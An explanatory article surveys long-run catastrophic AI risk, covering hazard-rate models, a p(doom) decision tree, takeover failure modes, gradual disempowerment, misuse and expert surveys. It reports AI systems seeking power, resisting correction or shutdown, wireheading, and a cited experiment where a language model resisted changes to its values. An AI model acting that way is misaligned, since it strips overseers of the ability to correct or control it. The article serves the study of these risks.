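# Long-run catastrophic risks from advanced AI: how they are modelled, what a collapse would cost, and whether settling space would help

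## What counts as a catastrophe, and how risk adds up over time

Long-run catastrophic risk from advanced artificial intelligence (AI) is the danger that AI will end or cripple human civilisation over the coming decades or centuries. Philosophers, economists and AI researchers study this danger alongside AI's potential benefits, since a system able to run an economy without people could make everyone rich or kill everyone. The economists Growiec and Prettner (2026) model both possibilities together in *The Economics of p(doom)*. The term "p(doom)" is an informal name for someone's probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. They start from transformative AI, meaning AI that can do every economically valuable task better than people and so could fully automate human labour. Other writers consider superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans in nearly every field. Either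 kind is misaligned if its goals conflict with long-run human flourishing.

### Four outcomes

An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) uses nearly the same definition. Both that paper and Growiec and Prettner follow the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord, whose book *The Precipice* helped standardise the vocabulary.

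Extinction is the easiest case to account for, because it permanently rules out any benefits AI might have brought people and everything else they might have done.

Civilisational collapse is the worldwide loss of industrial society and its institutions, with some people surviving. If their descendants rebuild, humanity may develop AI again and get its benefits late, but people who die in the collapse or live out their lives before the recovery never see those benefits. If nobody rebuilds, the loss is permanent. In an interview with Andy Fitch, Ord gave the example of a disaster that ruins the environment so badly that people remain foragers forever. A permanent collapse may look the same for generations as one that humanity later recovers from, but only the permanent one is an existential catastrophe.

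In permanent disempowerment, humans survive but can never again steer their own future. Ord compared this to the position of chimpanzees, a fairly intelligent species that lives at the mercy of a cleverer one. His "world in chains", where a totalitarian regime gains global power and cannot be dislodged, is a related case in which a few humans hold control. In either case, people might still receive reduced benefits from AI, such as medicine or material comfort, or none at all. Whoever or whatever was in charge would decide, and people could not correct a bad result.

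Researchers define existential catastrophe differently. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) defines it as extinction or an "equally complete and permanent loss of human welfare". That definition excludes a comfortable captivity, whereas Growiec and Prettner include permanent disempowerment in their probability of doom. Two people could therefore agree about what AI will do and still report different probabilities of existential catastrophe.

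Collapse is also hard to classify. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Greaves (2023) asks whether the definition should depend on how things actually turn out or on humanity's prospects at the time, and, if prospects matter, whether to measure the loss of expected value or of potential. Suppose a collapse leaves survivors with an even chance of rebuilding. Half the expected value of the future might be lost that day, but humanity's potential arguably remains because the survivors could recover. Someone who judges by outcomes would have to wait, perhaps for thousands of years, to classify the event.

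### Hazard rate and survival probability

A probability of catastrophe means little without a time period. A 10% chance over the next decade and a 10% chance over the next millennium are very different predictions. The hazard rate, written m(t), avoids this ambiguity because it is the chance of catastrophe per unit of time at time t, given that none has happened yet.

From the hazard rate one can work out M(t), the probability that humanity is still safe at time t. M starts at 1. Over a short interval dt, a fraction m(t)dt of the remaining probability disappears, so that

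dM/dt = −m(t)M(t), and hence M(t) = exp(−∫₀ᵗ m(s) ds).

The integral in the exponent is the cumulative risk, the running total of the hazard so far. Growiec and Prettner also use M(t) to calculate humanity's expected lifespan, by adding up the survival probability over all future years. When the hazard stays constant at m, the probability of surviving to time t is exp(−mt) and the expected lifespan is 1/m.

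If the hazard is a constant 0.1% a year, the chance of catastrophe within a century is 1 − exp(−0.1), or about 9.5%. The chance of lasting 1,000 years is exp(−1), or about 37%, and the expected lifespan is 1,000 years. The table compares this case with hazards ten times lower and ten times higher. All three hazards are illustrations, not estimates of the danger from AI.

| Constant hazard per year | Chance of catastrophe within 100 years | Chance of lasting 1,000 years | Expected lifespan |
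|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 1.0% | 90.5% | 10,000 years |
| 0.1% | 9.5% | 37% | 1,000 years |
| 1% | 63% | 0.005% | 100 years |

Adding up the yearly risks is reasonably accurate over short periods but not over long ones. At 0.1% a year, the sum over a century is 10%, close to the true 9.5%. Over a millennium the sum is 100%, yet humanity has a better than one-in-three chance of coming through. The expected lifespan, 1,000 years at this rate, can also mislead, because a few very long survivals pull the average up. The odds of still being safe fall below even after about 693 years. If the risk stays constant, past survival doesn't change the expected time remaining, so a civilisation that has already lasted 500 years can still expect another 1,000.

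For comparison, Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite work by Snyder-Beattie and colleagues on natural dangers such as asteroids and supervolcanoes. Snyder-Beattie's group used the record of past catastrophes and the typical survival of mammal species to put the natural risk to humanity below 1 in 870,000 a year, or about 1 in 8,700 per century. The 0.1% annual risk in the example is at least 870 times higher. Anyone who considers such a risk realistic must believe that human activity has become far more dangerous to humanity than natural hazards are.

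If the hazard never falls below some fixed level above zero, cumulative risk grows without limit over time and catastrophe is eventually certain. Trammell and Aschenbrenner point out that humanity has a chance of avoiding catastrophe forever only if cumulative risk stays finite, which roughly means that the world must keep getting safer. For example, if the hazard starts at 0.1% a year and shrinks by 1% of its current value each year, cumulative risk over all time totals about 0.1, and the chance of never suffering a catastrophe is about 90%.

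The hazard also has to fall fast enough. Growiec and Prettner mention a borderline case in which survival probability declines as 1/t. The hazard keeps shrinking, but extinction is still certain, even though the expected lifespan is infinite.

The "time of perils" hypothesis is that existential risk is high now but will drop to a very low level if humanity gets through this period. Trammell and Aschenbrenner note that anyone who believes the present hazard is high can hope for a long future only if some version of this hypothesis is true. This gives them a reason to want the hypothesis to be true, but it is not evidence for it.

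### Background risk and transition risk

Background risk, also called state risk, accumulates for as long as a situation lasts, while transition risk, or step risk, arises only in passing from one situation to another. The philosopher Nick Bostrom appears to have originated the distinction, according to *State vs. step risk*, an entry on the EA Forum, an effective altruism discussion site. Asteroids are the standard example of background risk. Without the means to deflect them, the chance of a collision by 2030 is higher than by 2029 because there is another year in which to be hit. In their slides, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) give two examples of transition risk, an experiment in a frontier virology laboratory and the building of an AI whose effects are unknown but immediate.

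The natural response to a background risk is to get out of the dangerous situation quickly. Trammell and Aschenbrenner show this with a model in which the hazard depends only on the level of technology. Each level's contribution to cumulative risk is its hazard multiplied by the time spent there. If one stage carried an illustrative hazard of 0.1% a year, passing through it in 50 years would add 0.05 to cumulative risk, and passing through in 25 years would add half that. Standing still is the worst policy in this model, because the hazard then stays positive forever. They imagine a shock that returns the world to its 1924 state. The yearly danger might fall at first, but humanity would live through the nuclear standoffs and biological hazards of the past century again, and if this happened enough times, one of the repeats would presumably end in disaster.

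This result alone is not an argument for speeding up AI. It holds when every technology that affects risk accelerates together, including protective ones. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a counterexample in which safety measures improve on a fixed timetable while dangerous technology accelerates. In that case, acceleration can reduce the probability of long-run survival from a positive value to zero. Speeding up AI capabilities without a matching increase in AI safety efforts resembles the counterexample more than the original model.

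The time spent matters much less for a transition risk. If launching a system carries a one-off 5% chance of catastrophe, the chance is 5% whether the launch happens this year or in thirty years, unless someone uses the interval to make the system safer. Trammell and Aschenbrenner model this hazard as proportional to the speed of technological development raised to a power, ζ. When ζ is 1, pace has no direct effect on the total risk, because going twice as fast doubles the yearly danger but halves the number of years. When ζ is above 1, running several risky experiments at once is more dangerous than running them in sequence, so slowing down helps, although in their model a change in safety policy could offset this. Stopping development altogether brings a pure transition risk to zero but does not reduce dangers that are already present. In the abstract of the December 2025 version of their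 paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner criticise earlier studies for treating stagnation as perfectly safe.

The EA Forum entry associates background risk with nature and transition risk with human activity, and infers that most existential risk comes from transitions. These associations are only approximate. Humans made nuclear weapons, but the danger from a nuclear standoff adds up with every year it continues, as background risk does.

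AI probably poses both a one-off risk and a continuing one. The economist Chad Jones has modelled its development as a one-off gamble. Growiec and Prettner also allow the danger to arrive later, for instance because an AI that was well aligned at first resists correction once circumstances change. In that case, a second period of risk follows a successful launch.

Delaying superintelligence allows time to make it safer but prolongs exposure to other dangers. Suppose that launching it today would carry a 10% chance of catastrophe, that 50 years of safety research would halve that chance, and that other dangers carry a hazard of 0.1% a year until a successful launch ends them. Launching now gives a 90% chance of survival. Waiting gives exp(−0.05) × 0.95, or about 90.4%, which is almost the same. If the background hazard were twice as high, waiting would be clearly worse, at about 86%. But if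 superintelligence would not reduce the other dangers, humanity would face them either way, and waiting would be clearly better. Much of the disagreement about how fast to develop AI is over inputs like these, which nobody has measured.

### When a loss falls, and who bears it

Hazard rates show how likely a catastrophe is by a given date. Estimating its cost requires two further choices, both at least partly ethical.

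The first is the discount rate, the yearly rate at which a calculation reduces the weight of later benefits. At a rate ρ, well-being t years from now gets the weight exp(−ρt). Growiec and Prettner try rates from 0.2% to 5% a year. A benefit a century away keeps 82% of its weight at the lowest rate and less than 1% at the highest. Reasons for using a positive rate include people's impatience and their fear of dying before the benefit comes.

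With a constant hazard m and a discount rate ρ, a future benefit has the weight exp(−(ρ + m)t), so the hazard has the same effect as a higher discount rate. For example, at a 2% discount rate, a benefit of one unit a year for as long as humanity lasts is worth 50 units with no hazard and about 48 with a hazard of 0.1% a year, a reduction of less than 5%. Without discounting, the same hazard reduces the value from infinity to 1,000 units. Growiec and Prettner observe that at a zero discount rate, a future in which humans never die out is better than any future that ends, however rich people are before the end, while at a positive rate early riches can outweigh a later extinction.

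The second choice is whose interests to count. On a person-affecting view, we count only people who exist or will exist whatever we choose. On an impersonal view, we also count people who will exist only if humanity survives. Suppose 8 billion people have 40 years left on average, and without a catastrophe humanity would continue at that size for another 1,000 years. The loss from immediate extinction is then 320 billion years of life on the person-affecting view and 8 trillion on the impersonal one, 25 times as much. These numbers too are only illustrative, and a longer or more populous future would widen the gap without limit.

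The choice can also change which risks look worth taking. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, adopts a person-affecting stance and likens developing superintelligence to "risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise prove fatal". People now alive will die anyway unless medicine improves dramatically, so on his models they should often accept even a high probability of catastrophe for the chance of a much longer life. In his online introduction to the paper, Bostrom writes that he had meant to analyse the question from the impersonal side too, but set that part aside because of length.

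The two views differ most oddly on a collapse followed by recovery. If civilisation falls before AI has delivered any benefits and takes 300 years to rebuild, everyone now alive loses those benefits as completely as if humanity had died out. On an impersonal view with little or no discounting, the same collapse may be a delay that is terrible for those who live through it but small compared with the future that follows.

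## How advanced AI could end or cripple civilisation

Growiec and Prettner set out humanity's possible futures as a decision tree. Each fork has a probability, and two of the branches end in doom.

### The decision tree

The tree first splits on whether transformative AI arrives within a chosen period, which it does with probability p₁. If it doesn't, the economy grows much as before, and Growiec and Prettner count no existential risk from AI.

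If it does arrive, it takes over with probability p₂. AI then makes the most important decisions, and people can no longer interfere. Without a takeover, growth speeds up, but slow human decision-making holds it back. Growiec and Prettner again count no existential risk from AI in this case.

Economic and technical pressures could both lead to an AI takeover. A firm that keeps people in charge of every decision could lose business to a rival that lets AI decide faster, so managers may give up control even if they would rather keep it. An AI can also achieve almost any open-ended goal more easily if it has more resources and isn't switched off. It may therefore seek power whatever its final goal is, even if it is neither conscious nor hostile. This tendency is known as instrumental convergence.

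After a takeover, the outcome depends on the AI's goals, which are misaligned with probability p₃. Growiec and Prettner think alignment will be hard, partly because a highly intelligent system could have almost any goal. People also struggle to specify what they want, so they rely on stand-ins for human welfare, such as GDP, which become misleading when someone pushes hard to increase them. Training can also produce unintended goals, and developers could not try again to align the AI after a takeover.

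An AI that starts out aligned can still cause a disaster later. Growiec and Prettner call an AI corrigible if it corrects its goals in the light of new information and keeps them sound as it improves itself. They use p₄ for the probability that an aligned AI is not corrigible. In their example, an AI drives rapid economic growth that causes severe climate change. People would want to change course once they saw the danger, but an AI that was not corrigible would resist.

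To find the probability of each branch, multiply the probabilities along it. An AI that is misaligned from the start has probability p₁p₂p₃, and one that is aligned at first but uncorrectable has probability p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄. Only one of these can happen, so the total is their sum:

p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄.

If all four values are 0.5, the sum is 0.125 + 0.0625, or about 19%. The table gives the probability of every outcome in this case. The values illustrate complete ignorance and are not estimates.

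| Outcome | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Transformative AI does not arrive | 0.5 | 50% |
| It arrives but does not take over | 0.5 × 0.5 | 25% |
| It takes over and is misaligned | 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 | 12.5% |
| It takes over, aligned at first but uncorrectable | 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 | 6.25% |
| It takes over, aligned and corrigible | 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 | 6.25% |

Both routes to doom require a takeover, so halving p₂ halves the total probability, to about 9.4%. Halving p₃ or p₄ alone reduces it only to about 15.6%, because an AI that avoids one of these faults may still have the other.

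People with very different beliefs can arrive at nearly the same p(doom). In another of Growiec and Prettner's illustrations, transformative AI is certain to arrive but has only a 30% chance of taking over. With p₃ at 0.3 and p₄ at 0.5, p(doom) is again about 20%. Growiec and Prettner know of no study that has asked experts for the four probabilities separately, so it is hard to tell from an expert's p(doom) which step worries them.

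### Five ways a takeover could go wrong

Growiec and Prettner describe five failure modes. For most of them, they work out the survival probability M(t), where t is the time since the takeover.

In the simplest failure, the AI's goal gives no weight to people. The standard example is Bostrom's thought experiment about an AI that maximises paperclip production. It diverts energy and materials to paperclips, leaving nothing to keep people alive. M(t) falls to zero immediately, and so does humanity's expected lifespan after the takeover.

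The AI's goal may instead include some of what people need but leave out something essential, such as fresh water, oxygen or a survivable temperature. Providing the missing item uses resources without advancing the goal, so the AI cuts it to the minimum. This may not happen immediately, because separating what the goal includes from what it omits could require technology that doesn't exist yet. In that case, M(t) stays at 1 until the AI develops the technology, then drops to zero. For illustration, if this took 20 years, humanity would have exactly 20 years left.

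A goal can also be too broad, so that the AI provides what people want but also values something lethal to them. Growiec and Prettner give the examples of bacteria that are useful for producing energy but deadly to humans, and a new, addictive drug. The survival curve again stays flat at 1, then falls straight to zero. In both cases people could live very well until the drop, so years of prosperity under an AI would not prove that its goals were safe.

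In the fourth failure, the side effects of economic growth gradually raise the hazard rate. The side effects might include a growing danger of nuclear war or engineered disease, a build-up of pollution, or psychological harm to people who have lost their purpose and social ties. If people were still in charge, or the AI were corrigible, more resources would go into safety as the danger became clear, but an AI with fixed goals might never make that change.

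Growiec and Prettner try two formulas for this rising hazard. In one of them the hazard is proportional to the logarithm of consumption, with a constant ε for the strength of the link. If consumption starts at the subsistence level, which they set to 1, and grows at a rate g, then

m(t) = εgt, M(t) = exp(−εgt²/2), and the expected lifespan is √(π/(2εg)).

The survival curve starts almost flat, steepens, and then levels off towards zero. If, for illustration, ε is 0.001 and consumption grows by 30% a year, humanity has a 69% chance of lasting 50 years and a 22% chance of lasting 100, with an expected lifespan of about 72 years. At 5% growth, the expected lifespan is about 177 years. Growing six times as fast therefore divides the expected lifespan by about 2.4, the square root of six.

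In their other formula, the hazard rises towards a ceiling, so the curve eventually declines at a steady rate, as it does under a constant hazard. Catastrophe is eventually certain under both formulas, but this follows from the assumption that nobody ever acts to reduce the hazard.

In the last failure mode, the AI stops working after people have come to depend on it. It might alter itself so that it receives unlimited reward without doing its job, which AI researchers call wireheading. By then it would have replaced much of the world's machinery with equipment that people could not understand or repair. Growiec and Prettner give no survival formula here and write that the failure "may or may not" be an existential threat, depending on the state of the world at the time. One could draw M(t) as flat until the AI stops, then dropping to the chance that people survive and recover.

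### Sudden and accumulating catastrophes

Atoosa Kasirzadeh of Carnegie Mellon University distinguishes sudden from gradual routes to catastrophe in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*. Decisive risk comes from an abrupt, large-scale event that causes an existential catastrophe. Accumulative risk builds through smaller disruptions that weaken society over time, until a triggering event causes an irreversible collapse.

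The decisive route begins with a single misaligned superintelligence. In Kasirzadeh's account of the paperclip example, the AI first gains control of computing resources. Financial markets, factories, power grids and communications depend on one another, so control over one system gives it a way into the next. Each gain makes it more capable, which helps it to gain more and to overcome human resistance. A shortage of prey limits the number of predators in nature, but she sees no comparable limit on a superintelligence. This account assumes that influence runs almost entirely from the AI to the systems that depend on it.

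On the accumulative route, many AI systems each do limited damage in one part of society. The damage then spreads to connected parts and combines with harm from elsewhere. For example, one AI's mistake may grow as other systems build on its output. As institutions weaken, they lose the ability to repair themselves, and each new disruption is more likely to make things worse. Eventually a modest shock can bring down the whole system.

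Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a thought experiment set in 2040, which she calls the "perfect storm MISTER". MISTER stands for manipulation, insecurity threats, surveillance and erosion of trust, economic destabilisation, and rights infringement. By then, automation has eliminated nearly 40% of pre-2025 jobs, fake videos and propaganda have ruined public debate, and criminals have turned insecure household devices into networks for attacking infrastructure. An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts off power grids on three continents. Markets crash, riots break out, and people are too distrustful to cooperate on repairs. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars. All these details, including the 40% figure, are invented.

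Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. She replies that today's world is far more interconnected, and points to how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies everywhere. Interconnection is a good reason to think a collapse could become global, but a weak reason to think it would be permanent. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) point out in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that people live in many places and circumstances, and that some could adapt even after an unprecedented disaster. Anyone arguing for extinction therefore has to show why none of them would adapt, and anyone arguing for permanent collapse has to show why nobody could rebuild.

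Growiec and Prettner sort their own failure modes into Kasirzadeh's decisive and accumulative risks. They classify three as decisive: an AI that gives people no weight, one whose goal omits something people need, and one whose goal includes something lethal. A sudden catastrophe still counts as decisive if it comes after a long delay. They classify mounting side effects as accumulative, although these follow an AI takeover, which Kasirzadeh's accumulative route doesn't require.

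They don't classify the scenario in which AI stops working. It has features of both types, since the shutdown is a single, sudden event but is so dangerous only because people have spent years losing the skills and equipment to manage without AI.

### Gradual disempowerment

People could also lose control without a triggering disaster or an AI that seeks power. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) starts from the claim that economies, states and cultures currently serve people fairly well. People steer these systems deliberately by voting and choosing what to buy. They also have influence because the systems need their work and cooperation. Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence matters a great deal and is easy to overlook because no society has ever existed without it.

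Wages give people money to spend, and firms make what people will buy. About 60% of US GDP goes to labour, and consumer spending accounts for about 70%. If AI does the work more cheaply, most people lose their main source of income, and with it much of their say over what the economy produces. Competition pushes firms to replace workers even if no manager wants the result. Workers also have less reason to train for jobs they expect AI to take, which makes them even easier to replace.

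Governments need people to pay taxes, run offices and serve in the police and army. Even under a dictator, police and soldiers can refuse orders. Kulveit and colleagues compare a future AI-funded government with states that live on oil revenue, which depend less on taxes and tend to be less responsive to their citizens. A government that had also automated its police would have even less to fear from public anger.

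Culture has also depended on people, because ideas needed human minds to spread. A belief that destroyed its followers tended to disappear with them. If AI systems create ideas and pass them on to one another, harmful beliefs could outlast the communities they damage. Faster cultural change would also leave people less time to learn how to resist manipulation.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that using one of these systems to protect us from failures in another can move the problem elsewhere. If a government taxes AI profits and pays everyone an income, people can still afford food, but they depend on a government that no longer depends on their taxes. Companies that profit from AI can also use their wealth to influence laws and public opinion, as the tobacco industry did for decades.

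Kulveit and colleagues use "relative disempowerment" for an outcome in which people may be richer than they are today but control a shrinking share of the economy. In "absolute disempowerment", AI-run businesses outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until people struggle to meet basic needs. Kulveit and colleagues count a permanent loss of human influence as an existential catastrophe in itself and think it could lead to extinction.

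Each AI might follow its instructions correctly throughout this process, so better alignment of individual systems wouldn't be enough to stop it. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes one version, in which widespread use of AI displaces workers until they cannot afford to live. Much of the protection against this would have to come after AI is in use, through managing how society adopts it and making sure people's needs are met.

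Some steps have more evidence than others. Firms already have reasons to automate, but nobody has seen a whole society lose control in this way. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), which examines disempowerment among people who already use language models, suggests an intermediate stage in which people will probably compete with teams of humans and AI before they compete with independent AI agents. If those teams win but their work reflects human values less well, important decisions could start to drift away from those values. The paper treats the scenario of Kulveit and colleagues as a more permanent and widespread form of disempowerment than the one it studies, so evidence from present-day use can support only the early part of the argument.

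Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit and colleagues underestimate resistance. In their scenarios, feedback only makes the danger worse. Jedlička expects people to notice what is happening, organise and fight over it, and he thinks this conflict could slow, redirect or reverse the trend. Kulveit and colleagues do discuss protest and regulation, and explain why automated policing and economic competition might defeat them. But their conclusion depends on the pressure to adopt AI being stronger than the resistance, and they don't measure whether it would be. Resistance wouldn't necessarily make the world safer, since Jedlička thinks some of the worst disruption might come from social conflict over AI before the most advanced systems exist.

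### Misuse and accidents

Growiec and Prettner restrict their tree to AI takeovers. They acknowledge that malicious use and accidents make the total risk higher than their formula gives. Their tree leaves out much of what other classifications include. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists loss of control as only one part of a category called malfunctions, and has separate categories for malicious use and systemic risks.

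Aligning an AI with its user's wishes does not protect against misuse, because the user may want to cause harm. Biological weapons are the most discussed example. According to *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), international experts warned in an April 2026 consensus statement that AI's growing ability at tasks such as pathogen design is lowering the expertise needed for misuse. That could increase the number of people able to attempt an attack, but showing that an attack could kill everyone would require further evidence about how the disease would spread and why all defences would fail.

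A government or a small group could also use AI to seize power and keep it. Surveillance and automated weapons might let it rule without the cooperation of officials and soldiers. The result could be what Ord calls a "world in chains".

Sienicki and Sienicki point to the risk of accidents when organisations manage AI poorly or competitors deploy it unsafely. They also note that failures may no longer be isolated if essential institutions rely on the same models. If hospitals, banks and power companies all used one system with the same hidden fault, they could fail together, when each would normally help limit the damage from the others' failures.

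The right safeguard depends on the cause of the harm. *TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023) sorts AI's harms to society mainly by what the technology's creators intended and whether it serves those intentions. For example, restricting access might stop a terrorist, but it would not stop a company from causing harm with its own system.

It is simple to add misuse and accidents to the formula. Let q be the probability that they cause an existential catastrophe in a future where AI does not take over. The total then becomes

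p(doom) + (1 − p₁p₂)q.

If all four original values are 0.5 and q is 2%, an invented figure, the total rises from 18.75% to 20.25%. The new total still leaves out misuse that happens before a takeover and might prevent it.

### Testing the tree's assumptions

AI probably poses some existential risk even without a takeover, because people could misuse it or it could cause accidents. Kasirzadeh also argues that her point about accumulating harm applies to narrower systems, so there might be some risk even if transformative AI never arrives.

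Growiec and Prettner could answer part of this objection by defining takeover broadly. They already allow for people handing over decisions voluntarily, which covers much of gradual disempowerment. But a broad definition would still miss cases where people keep the power to intervene and fail to use it. In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), Critch and Krueger discuss AI that leads to extinction even though humanity could have prevented it at every point. For example, pollution from an automated industry could slowly make Earth uninhabitable while governments argue about who should pay to shut it down. This would cause extinction without a takeover, because people would never have lost the ability to act.

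Growiec and Prettner also assume that a takeover is irreversible, because they expect AI's capabilities to grow much faster than human ones. That is persuasive for a superintelligence that already controls the world's weapons and factories, but less so for a takeover that happens one decision at a time, since people may still be able to replace a system or take back authority in the early stages. Sienicki and Sienicki add that a widening gap between AI's capabilities and people's means of control doesn't prove that control has failed, because existing safeguards may still be good enough.

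The other definitions leave more room for recovery. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes loss of control as having "no clear path to regaining control", which is a weaker condition than having no path at all. In Growiec and Prettner's own last failure mode, the loss of control is not permanent either, because the AI's rule ends when the AI stops working. If people had, say, a 20% chance of regaining control before any permanent harm, the 19% in the example would fall to 15%. People would have no such chance if the AI killed everyone immediately.

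Growiec and Prettner also count every aligned but uncorrectable AI as leading to catastrophe, but this would happen only if its original goals contained or developed a flaw serious enough to end or permanently disempower humanity. They argue that our understanding of human needs will almost certainly change, as it has in the past. But outdated goals would not necessarily be catastrophic. An AI that permanently enforced today's ideas about a good life might disappoint later generations without destroying them, although losing the power to revise those ideas could itself count as permanent disempowerment. If only half of uncorrectable AIs led to doom, the probability of doom in the example would be about 16% instead of 19%.

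The term "uncorrectable" is also ambiguous. Growiec and Prettner want an AI that can revise its own goals as it learns, which is different from one that lets people switch it off or reprogram it. An AI might refuse to be switched off and still improve its understanding of what people need, so resistance to human control does not necessarily put it on the branch that leads to doom. Growiec and Prettner cite an experiment in which Greenblatt and colleagues (2024) observed the language model Claude resisting changes to its values. This is evidence that such resistance can occur, but not that it would be catastrophic.

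*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) examines whether the best-known arguments about AI resisting shutdown strengthen the case for existential risk. It concludes that a clearer account of the problem may create difficulties for those arguments. It also finds that some proposed technical solutions carry a high "safety tax", meaning that they make the AI safer but much less useful. Developers under competitive pressure might be reluctant to adopt them.

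### Could AI remain a controllable tool?

Many experts doubt that AI will take over. Growiec and Prettner cite a survey by Field, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), which found two camps, one that sees AI as a controllable tool and another that sees it as an uncontrollable agent. The first camp thinks people decide what AI may do, which systems it can reach and when to replace it. One respondent thought unethical use of AI by corporations was the more pressing danger at present. Another doubted that current methods would lead to general AI, which amounts to a low value for p₁. That doubt is now more contentious. Growiec and Prettner cite researchers who argue that artificial general intelligence already exists, though it has not transformed the economy.

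The tool camp has a point that a takeover requires more than intelligence. An AI can't use a power grid or a bank account unless someone connects it or it breaks in. The Singapore Consensus, published in August 2026, reports growing evidence that AI systems have some of the abilities needed to undermine control, but, citing the International AI Safety Report, it says those abilities were still insufficient for a loss of control. This supports the claim that people can control the systems studied so far, but it doesn't settle whether they could control more capable ones, especially if the owners deliberately give those systems more freedom.

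Owners have strong reasons to let an AI act alone, because one that needs permission for every action is slower and less profitable. Growiec and Prettner therefore expect competition to remove human oversight. Kulveit and colleagues suggest laws that require oversight of critical decisions, but they expect companies and countries to evade them as the cost of obeying rises. The tool camp's case therefore depends on institutions that can withstand this pressure, as well as on technology that is controllable in principle.

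Limiting an AI to giving advice may not keep it a tool either. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) argues that a system that can only talk gains influence as its user stops questioning its answers. A safety check before release might correctly find that no single answer could do much harm. But over months of use the person may come to follow the advice automatically, and the check would no longer reflect the risk. This is a gradual form of takeover in which the user keeps the formal right to decide.

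If the tool camp is right, p₂ is low and most of the risk that Growiec and Prettner describe disappears. With p₂ at 1% and the other three values at 0.5, p(doom) is about 0.4%. But a tool that always obeys will also obey people who want to cause harm. At the illustrative q of 2%, misuse and accidents would contribute about five times as much risk as a takeover.

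## How likely researchers think these outcomes are

There is no record of past AI catastrophes from which to calculate a rate, so every published probability of one is a judgement. Researchers collect these judgements through surveys of AI specialists, forecasting tournaments and prediction websites, and some well-known people announce their own. The decision tree doesn't supply an independent estimate, because Growiec and Prettner chose values for it that roughly reproduce existing figures.

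### Surveys of AI researchers

The best-known survey comes from AI Impacts, a research group that polls people who have published at leading AI conferences. In 2023 it asked them how likely future advances in AI were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", with no time limit. Among the 1,321 researchers who answered, the median estimate was 5% and the mean was 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026).

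AI Impacts repeated the survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. This time the median was 10% and the mean 18.3%, according to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian news site Portfolio. AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses, received 2,052 replies, and kept 1,580 after removing those from people it had invited by mistake.

The doubling of the median overstates the change. The mean rose by only about two points, and the median only just reached 10%, since just 51% of respondents across three versions of the question gave that figure or higher. Opinions also varied widely. Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* gives the quartiles as 1%, 10% and 25%, and concludes that the field has no consensus for an outsider to trust. If we thought each respondent equally likely to be right, we would use the mean as our probability,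 which is nearly twice the median.

Both numbers cover futures in which people live on under AI's rule as well as extinction, so neither is a probability of extinction alone. People often lose this distinction when they repeat the result. According to TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026), Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns against building superintelligence with current methods, described the median view as about a 10% chance that AI "kills us all". AI Impacts did not ask about that outcome alone, or about a civilisational collapse from which people later recover.

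Changes in wording can also change the answers. In 2023 some respondents got a version of the question that covered only catastrophes caused by people's inability to control advanced AI. Their median answer was 10%, compared with 5% for the broader question, even though the narrower event can't be more likely than the broader one. Adding a 100-year limit to the broader question left the median at 5%, which IFLScience's *Many artificial intelligence researchers think there's a chance AI could destroy humanity* mistakenly calls a mean. Either most respondents expected any catastrophe to come within a century or they paid little attention to the time limit.

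The 2024 answers about timing are even harder to reconcile. Researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, but when AI Impacts asked about automating every occupation, they gave the same chance by 2098. Occupations consist of tasks, so the two dates should be close. Portfolio reports that AI Impacts could not fully explain the 56-year gap.

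Only about one in ten of the people invited replied. AI Impacts compared response rates in 2023 and found them similar in most groups, but worried researchers within each group may still have been more likely to answer. AI Impacts thinks that researchers at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented, because those companies now publish less. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports criticism that the framing of the extinction question encourages alarm. The survey's leader replies in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that people underrate the survey's methods because of misunderstandings.

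Researchers can take existential risk seriously and still be more concerned about other harms. In a separate study of more than 4,000 AI researchers, only 3% named existential risk as their main concern in an open-ended question. In the 2024 AI Impacts survey, 83% of respondents were substantially or extremely concerned about AI making false information easier to spread, compared with 46% for powerful AI with badly set goals.

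### Tournaments and prediction sites

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament for 80 specialists and 89 superforecasters, who had unusually accurate records on earlier questions. Participants made forecasts, tried to persuade one another and then revised them. The superforecasters' median probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 0.38%, while the AI specialists' median was 3%. Both groups answered the same question, so wording can't explain this eightfold difference. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* gives the tournament's result as nearly 3% without mentioning the superforecasters' much lower figure.

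The institute also asked about a lesser catastrophe, in which AI causes the deaths of at least a tenth of humanity within a five-year period. The superforecasters put the chance of this by 2100 at about 2% and the AI specialists at 12%. These are probably the closest figures to an estimate for civilisational collapse, but the question was about deaths, and a society could lose a tenth of its people without losing its industry or institutions.

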